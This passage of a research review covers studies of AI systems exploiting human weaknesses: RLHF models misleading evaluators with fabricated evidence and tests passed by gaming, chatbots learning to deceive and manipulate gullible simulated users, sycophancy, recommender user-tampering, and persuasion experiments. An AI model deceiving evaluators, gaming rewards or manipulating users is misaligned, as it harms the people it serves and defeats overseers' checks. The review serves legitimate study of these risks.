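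| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

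Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first case, they judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the others, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which the programs often passed.

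The reward for programs was a simple model of a human rater. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they saw that people usually checked a program with two or three easy tests, so they rewarded the model being trained for passing the two easiest tests available. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The reward also reproduced people's oversights. A reward model fitted to ratings does the same less visibly, because it has to learn the raters' errors to predict their ratings.

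When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not the training method. The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

### Simulated users and audiences

A chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves, and their feedback is free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users in four settings.

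| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience that followed if they tried it | To leave out the dangers and encourage them |
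| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model mostly behaved well at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2 percent of the users exploitable. Background notes portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of the 2 percent while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes were worded differently, even when they didn't mention gullibility. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this model scored the same as the original.

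Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Having a separate language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

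The main limitation of the study by Williams and colleagues is that it involved no real users. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show how such feedback affects training, not how many people would give it. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. However, their finding about the 2 percent suggests that a small minority of real users giving such feedback might be enough to teach a model to behave badly.

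In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) also used simulated people, but only asked them which message they preferred. They trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose one message from each pair, and El and Zou trained each model on the chosen messages. Although El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful, harmful content such as disinformation and populist rhetoric increased in nine of ten comparisons.

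Some of these increases sound larger than they are. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 189 percent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For Llama, the share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. False claims can explain very little of this preference, because they appeared in only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches, compared with 2.3 percent before training.

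### How a mild preference produces a sycophantic chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, four days into its release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

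Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

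Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how training changes the probability that a model agrees with a user's mistake. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer gets a reward higher by $g$ than every correcting one. If $p$ is the probability of agreeing before training, $p'$ the probability afterwards and $k$ the strength of training, then

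$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{kg}$$

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to $g=0.5$, and the model initially agrees with 20 percent of mistakes. After training, it agrees with 29 percent if $k=1$, 65 percent if $k=4$ and 93 percent if $k=8$. The calculation requires the model to know only what the user said.

Shapira and colleagues also measured $g$ in publicly available reward models, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, so stronger optimization can also make a model more truthful.

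Raters' preference for agreement seems weaker and less consistent than many people assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of about 11 points. In the others, the gaps were about 9 and 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right.

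The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions. It was slightly negative in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings gathered in five countries to capture diverse values. The gap therefore seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these ratings, so they can't say how much of the bias a model would learn.

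Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading rules for them. Some of the rules penalized disagreement with the user. Small models trained under rules that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under rules that emphasized the opposite.

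Training can also amplify a bias that raters don't share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, started with a model whose better answers also tended to contain the word "AI". Raters chose those answers for their quality, but the comparisons didn't record why. After training on the comparisons, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent. In related tests, brand promotion and political propaganda also became more common. When the biased answers were no better than the others, the bias didn't grow.

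The problem arose even though these raters made no mistakes, because they could only compare answers the model itself had produced. The model therefore influenced the data that later trained it, much as a system can influence people's answers by choosing the questions. Hahm and colleagues created the link between bias and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

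### Do these systems have a model of people's errors?

A system can exploit people's errors without a model of them. It may just repeat whatever earned approval, like the sales page that ended up with B as its default. Such habits could explain most of the results above. Even targeting the 2 percent requires only a rule that links certain descriptions of users to certain replies.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots do more than this. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Chen and colleagues read a chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social status from its internal activity. *Social Priors* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues on a model's assumptions about the user, such as that the user is seeking validation. The assumptions the model reported predicted how sycophantic its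 answer would be, and changing their internal representation changed the sycophancy, so the assumptions help to cause it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect in 14 language models. When given a short profile of the user, the models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to details about the particular user.

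But a model of the user is not necessarily a model of their biases. A chatbot may register that someone wants reassurance without registering whether they would mistake it for good advice. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for sycophancy about facts. Language models normally revise their answers based on what they read in a conversation, and they may give a user's unsupported claims too much weight.

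A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually arrives at its reply, so it may not settle whether the model has learned to exploit raters' mistakes. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in writing before it replied, the reasoning often described manipulating the user, and almost always presented this as for the user's own good. The researchers concluded that training had distorted the reasoning to justify whatever had earned approval.

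Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception inside their models using a detector. It had identified faulty programs almost perfectly when another model was deliberately trained to write them, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. Perhaps these models had no internal record that they were misleading anyone, or perhaps the detector measured the wrong signal.

El and Zou made a more direct comparison by training two versions of each model, one only to write winning messages and the other also to predict what the audience would think of them. The second version was slightly more successful on average, but the overall effect on harmful content was about the same. A better model of the audience therefore didn't clearly lead to more deception, although both versions may already have learned a lot about audiences from earlier training.

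A better test would be to change the rater's weaknesses after training. Suppose Wen and colleagues' programming model learned from a reliable source that the next evaluator would run every available test. If it had only a habit, it would probably keep writing programs that pass easy tests and fail harder ones. If it had a model of evaluators' errors and used it to seek approval, it should change its approach, and also exploit a new weakness it had only read about. This matters to developers because better checking can defeat a habit, but a system that models its evaluators could look for whatever the new checks miss.

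## Do recommender systems exploit or change what users want?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and products people see online, and are probably the most widely used learned models of human behaviour. There is some evidence that they serve impulses people would rather not indulge. Field experiments show that feeds can shift opinions slightly. But only simulations have shown a recommender changing people's preferences because the new preferences are easier to satisfy.

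A social media feed typically ranks posts by engagement, meaning how likely the user is to respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A platform that ranks this way assumes that people want whatever they respond to, much as the naive budgeting assistant assumed that its user wanted an expensive gym contract.

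### Why more engagement can leave users worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value $v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The reflective self's expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

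$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items the user sees only because impulse keeps the user on the platform. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

Take the invented values $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, so that the reflective self wants ten items on average.

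| Impulsive appeal $p$ | Items seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can change only $p$ and wants the longest sessions will set $p$ to 10/11, where the user gets nothing from the visit. A platform that can also change its content could reach the same average of 20 items per session by keeping $p$ at zero and offering content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with $q=0.95$. The user's benefit would then be 20. The platform therefore can't tell from the average session length whether it is helping the user.

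Predicting engagement more accurately can leave users worse off. A platform with a rough model might stop at $p=0.8$ and leave the user some benefit, while one with perfect predictions would stop just short of the point where the user quits. The platform needs information about the user's reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys, which could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the difference between their intended and actual stay is $p/(1-p)$, so the platform can calculate $p$ from it.

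If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that each is worth $2+p$, the user is better off with some temptation than with none, and best off when $p$ is about 0.68. Maximizing engagement would raise $p$ to about 0.95, where the benefit is again zero.

### The incentive to change users

The users in this model have preferences that never change. If recommendations can change what people want, a system has another way to improve its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks. Like the earlier system that chose whichever default made customers easier to predict, it can increase its reward by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

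They simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic raises a user's interest in it, and where users visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. They first trained an ordinary recommender to predict clicks. Then they trained 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. The goal was still accuracy, but users' interests and the mix of users now changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This kind of selection can favour recommenders that have made their users predictable, even if none of them plans ahead.

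Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result is about how a training method can amplify it. They also tried moving the recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender would benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to plan ahead. It showed each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. Seeing posts from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side. Some studies have found this effect in real social media users.

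The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them would change their preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend differently in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Path-specific objectives, a proposed training method, aim to remove the incentive to use such effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to tamper each time they retrained it, even though tampering gained it little. A simple strategy of recommending ten posts at random and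 then sticking with the most-clicked source earned a similar reward.

### Estimating preference shifts in advance

An induced preference shift is easier to prevent if developers can predict it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before a new recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. Training adjusts it until those estimates, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose, give the user's actual next choice a high probability. To test a new recommender, they use the network to simulate the user's next choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

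This shows how preferences would move, but not whether the movement is unwanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare it with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. They call the second a natural shift. Let $x_t$ be the item a user chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences at that time, $u_0$ the initial ones and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ those under random recommendations. In their experiments, the penalized recommender maximizes the expected total over time of

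$$x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}$$

Each product measures how much someone with those preferences would value the item. The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two lower the recommender's score if it gains engagement by changing people's preferences, because users with their original preferences, or with those they would otherwise have developed, would not value the same items.

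They trained two recommenders on the same learned model of users, then scored both using the simulated users' true preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Natural shift | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 14 percent and prevented most of the unwanted shift. The learned model was less reliable for measuring the damage. It estimated the unpenalized recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36, though it ranked the two recommenders correctly.

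All of these users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that some preferences were easier to serve than others, which gave the recommender an incentive to change users' preferences. With real users, the baselines would be debatable, since a random feed only roughly approximates life without a recommender. The penalty would also discourage changes that people welcome, such as coming to like jazz.

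### Do feeds show people what they want to see?

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed), and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

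Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's internal tests had already found that ranking makes people spend more time on the site, yet it chose political tweets that people valued less, as one would expect if it served their impulses. This evidence is indirect, however, because some people may enjoy angry posts and not want to admit it in a survey.

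Following people's stated wishes also has problems. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with more to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would want to see.

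### Do feeds change people's opinions?

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that related experiments with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

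Turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

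The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking stopped. Another possibility is that people who had chosen a chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, respond differently from those who kept the default. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

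These results also complicate the audit by Milli and colleagues, who used the accounts people follow as a record of their deliberate choices. If the ranking influences whom people follow, the chronological feed already contains some of the ranking's effects, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

Two other experiments changed the ranking itself, using browser extensions that work without a platform's cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 users of X. For a week, they lowered the ranking of posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a 0–100 scale, feelings towards the opposing party became 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer such posts and 2.48 degrees colder with more. Anger while scrolling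 also fell with fewer of these posts and rose with more, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as news, constructive posts or posts likely to interest both parties. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The rankings applied only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed its feed on all devices might have a larger effect.

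Feeds can therefore change opinions, but this doesn't mean that recommenders change them to increase engagement. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, neither more nor less hostility in the feed had a significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent, so a recommender would have gained little by making people more hostile. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed increased engagement, but people may have found its posts more interesting. A direct test, which none of these field experiments ran, would compare a recommender trained on long-term engagement with one trained only on the next click.

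## Does a chatbot persuade better when it knows its listener?

In the largest study so far, chatbots were only slightly more persuasive when they had personal information about their listeners, which added less than half a percentage point to their effect on political opinions. A smaller study found a much larger benefit, and other experiments show that chatbots can strongly influence people without tailoring their message. Most of this research used a single short conversation, so it may understate what a chatbot could do after months with the same person.

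A chatbot can write a new argument for each listener and revise it after every reply, while a recommender system can only choose among existing posts. A detailed model of the listener ought therefore to be more useful to a chatbot. Researchers usually test this through personalization, which means giving the chatbot personal information, such as the listener's age or political views, to help it tailor its arguments.

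### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people in the United States hold ten-minute online debates. Each participant debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of one of 30 questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to tailor its arguments to these details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

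When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7 percent higher than if they had debated a person who lacked the data. Someone with an even chance of moving towards that human opponent would have a 64.5 percent chance of moving towards GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 21.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did not do significantly better when they had the data.

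Both figures compare GPT-4 with people, so neither directly shows how much the data helped it. Dividing one by the other suggests the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50 percent. But with about 150 debates in each group, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 100 percent.

Salvi and colleagues report that earlier studies of written messages also had mixed results. One found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 demographic and political data. Another found that ChatGPT's personalized messages were significantly more influential, and a third found that political advertisements were slightly more persuasive when matched to people's personalities.

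### What makes chatbots persuasive

Measuring small effects takes a much larger study. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one with several universities and published it in *Science* in December 2025. In the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The model tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

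Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. On average, the models moved opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.50 |
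| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way made an open model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

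Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways. They added the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it to the chatbot's instructions, trained chatbots on conversations that included this information and nine further details such as age and party, or gave all of it to the reward model. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

The reward model is a model of humans, because it predicts how people in general would respond. For the open models, using it added over five times as much persuasiveness on average as personal information did. The study therefore suggests that knowing a few facts about one listener adds little, but it gives no reason to think that modelling listeners is useless.

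Even the chatbots without personal information could adapt to what their listeners said. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages written by the same models. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the listener's objections, and some from having more time to make a case.

### More claims, but less accurate ones

The number of checkable claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of its success. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between the study's conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so some of this association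 may have other causes.

Chatbots told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, techniques that depend more on the listener, were less persuasive than chatbots told simply to "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences before making a case.

Another language model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

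The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and few people may choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and more capable ones might use personal information better.

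### Influence without tailoring

Giving a chatbot explicit psychological strategies may add as little to its persuasiveness as giving it personal information. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. One group had a neutral assistant, another had one with a manipulative goal, and a third had one with the same kind of goal plus a set of psychological strategies. People with either manipulative assistant were significantly more likely to shift towards harmful options than people with the neutral one. The manipulative assistant was as effective without the strategies as with them.

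The list of strategies may not have helped because the language model had already learned them from its training text. Knowledge of human weaknesses could therefore still help a persuader, but the experiment shows that people who want a manipulative assistant may not need to supply that knowledge themselves.

Google DeepMind (2026) also explicitly instructed a model to influence people for the worse on topics such as finance and health. In nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, the model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. These studies measure what deliberate misuse could achieve, but they do not show how much a model gains from knowing its target.

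An experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest evidence of strong influence without tailoring. It tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts working with an AI agent still make the important decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The analysts estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of an imaginary farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

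The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options, such as whether to give every farm equal weight or give large farms more. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60 percent of the time.

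The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation. This changed what analysts recommended by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices affected the estimates that the recommendations were based on. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

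A coin flip chose the agent's position, so the agent can't have succeeded by finding the option each analyst was most likely to accept. It could still have adapted its wording during the conversation, but it mostly did something simpler. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent argued for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. On 77 percent of the decisions, it gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, which KIberblick compares to anchoring. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

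The task made the analysts unusually easy to influence. They knew the statistical methods but had no experience of farming, as Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*. Both options were defensible, so many analysts were probably close to indifferent, which made them easier to steer, as in the earlier example with defaults.

Following the agent may also have been a reasonable way to save effort. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who left it out weren't necessarily denying its influence, although 52 percent of all the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

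An agent can have this kind of influence without anyone intending it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. It could therefore push many analysts in the same direction.

Systems in earlier experiments also did well without a model of the individual. The RaCaS reward schedule required only a general idea of what people enjoy, and the language models trained by Wen and colleagues misled evaluators with arguments that weren't tailored to anyone.

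### Why the effect of personalization might be small

These results may mean that a detailed model of the listener adds little to general skill at persuasion, or that researchers gave the chatbots too little information about each listener. The measured effects fit either explanation, because the benefit of personalization depends both on how differently people respond to arguments and on how well the chatbot can predict those differences.

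Suppose a chatbot chooses among $n$ arguments that work equally well on average. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of an argument's effect from one listener to another, and $r$ the correlation between the chatbot's predictions of these differences and the truth. If the differences follow a normal distribution and are independent between arguments, choosing the argument with the best prediction gains

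$$r \times s \times c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 arguments, $c_n$ is about 1.63. The following invented values give almost the same benefit for quite different reasons.

| Explanation | $s$, in points | $r$ | Benefit now | Benefit with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond similarly | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
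| People differ, but the chatbot can't tell how | 5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8.1 |

Even a perfect model of the listener would add little if people respond similarly, but if their responses differ a lot, better information could nearly double the 9.4-point average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

Some evidence suggests that $r$ is small when a chatbot has only a few personal details. Binz and colleagues found that such details barely improved predictions of people's choices, while two-hour interviews let Park and colleagues simulate people's survey answers fairly well. But Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the chatbots each listener's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it, which should be more useful for persuasion than age or party. This makes poor information a somewhat less likely explanation for the small effect.

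Language models infer their users' traits and tailor replies to them, as *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* also describes. Even in the groups without personalization, then, the chatbot may infer some of the profile's information from the conversation. If so, these experiments measure only what a profile adds to those inferences.

None of the personal information in the studies by Salvi and Hackenburg described how the listener tends to err. A person's age, party and opinions don't reveal whether they are unusually sensitive to defaults or to the wording of a question, so neither study tested an individual bias model. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, points out that personalization gives a persuader more options. It argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalization works best and how much it adds, instead of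 whether it works at all.

### What longer acquaintance could add

A chatbot that talks to someone every day could learn far more about them than these experiments provided, and it may also be good at getting people to reveal information. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI experiments in which 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive not to share information with an AI system. The AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that chatbots extracted the most when they offered empathy and emotional support, and that users had little awareness of the privacy risks.

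AI systems can also infer facts that nobody tells them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The same ability could help an agent build a detailed profile of its user, although identifying someone is different from knowing how to persuade them.

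A chatbot might persuade people better after long acquaintance even if it has learned nothing useful about them, because people may trust a familiar chatbot more. Gausen says that a system could persuade more effectively by using either its rapport with a user or what it has learned about them, and that influence can grow with repeated exposure. In a month-long AISI trial, 3,500 people talked to chatbots that encouraged a personal relationship to different degrees. Over time, people sought the chatbots' company more but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to the chatbots that encouraged a relationship moderately. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

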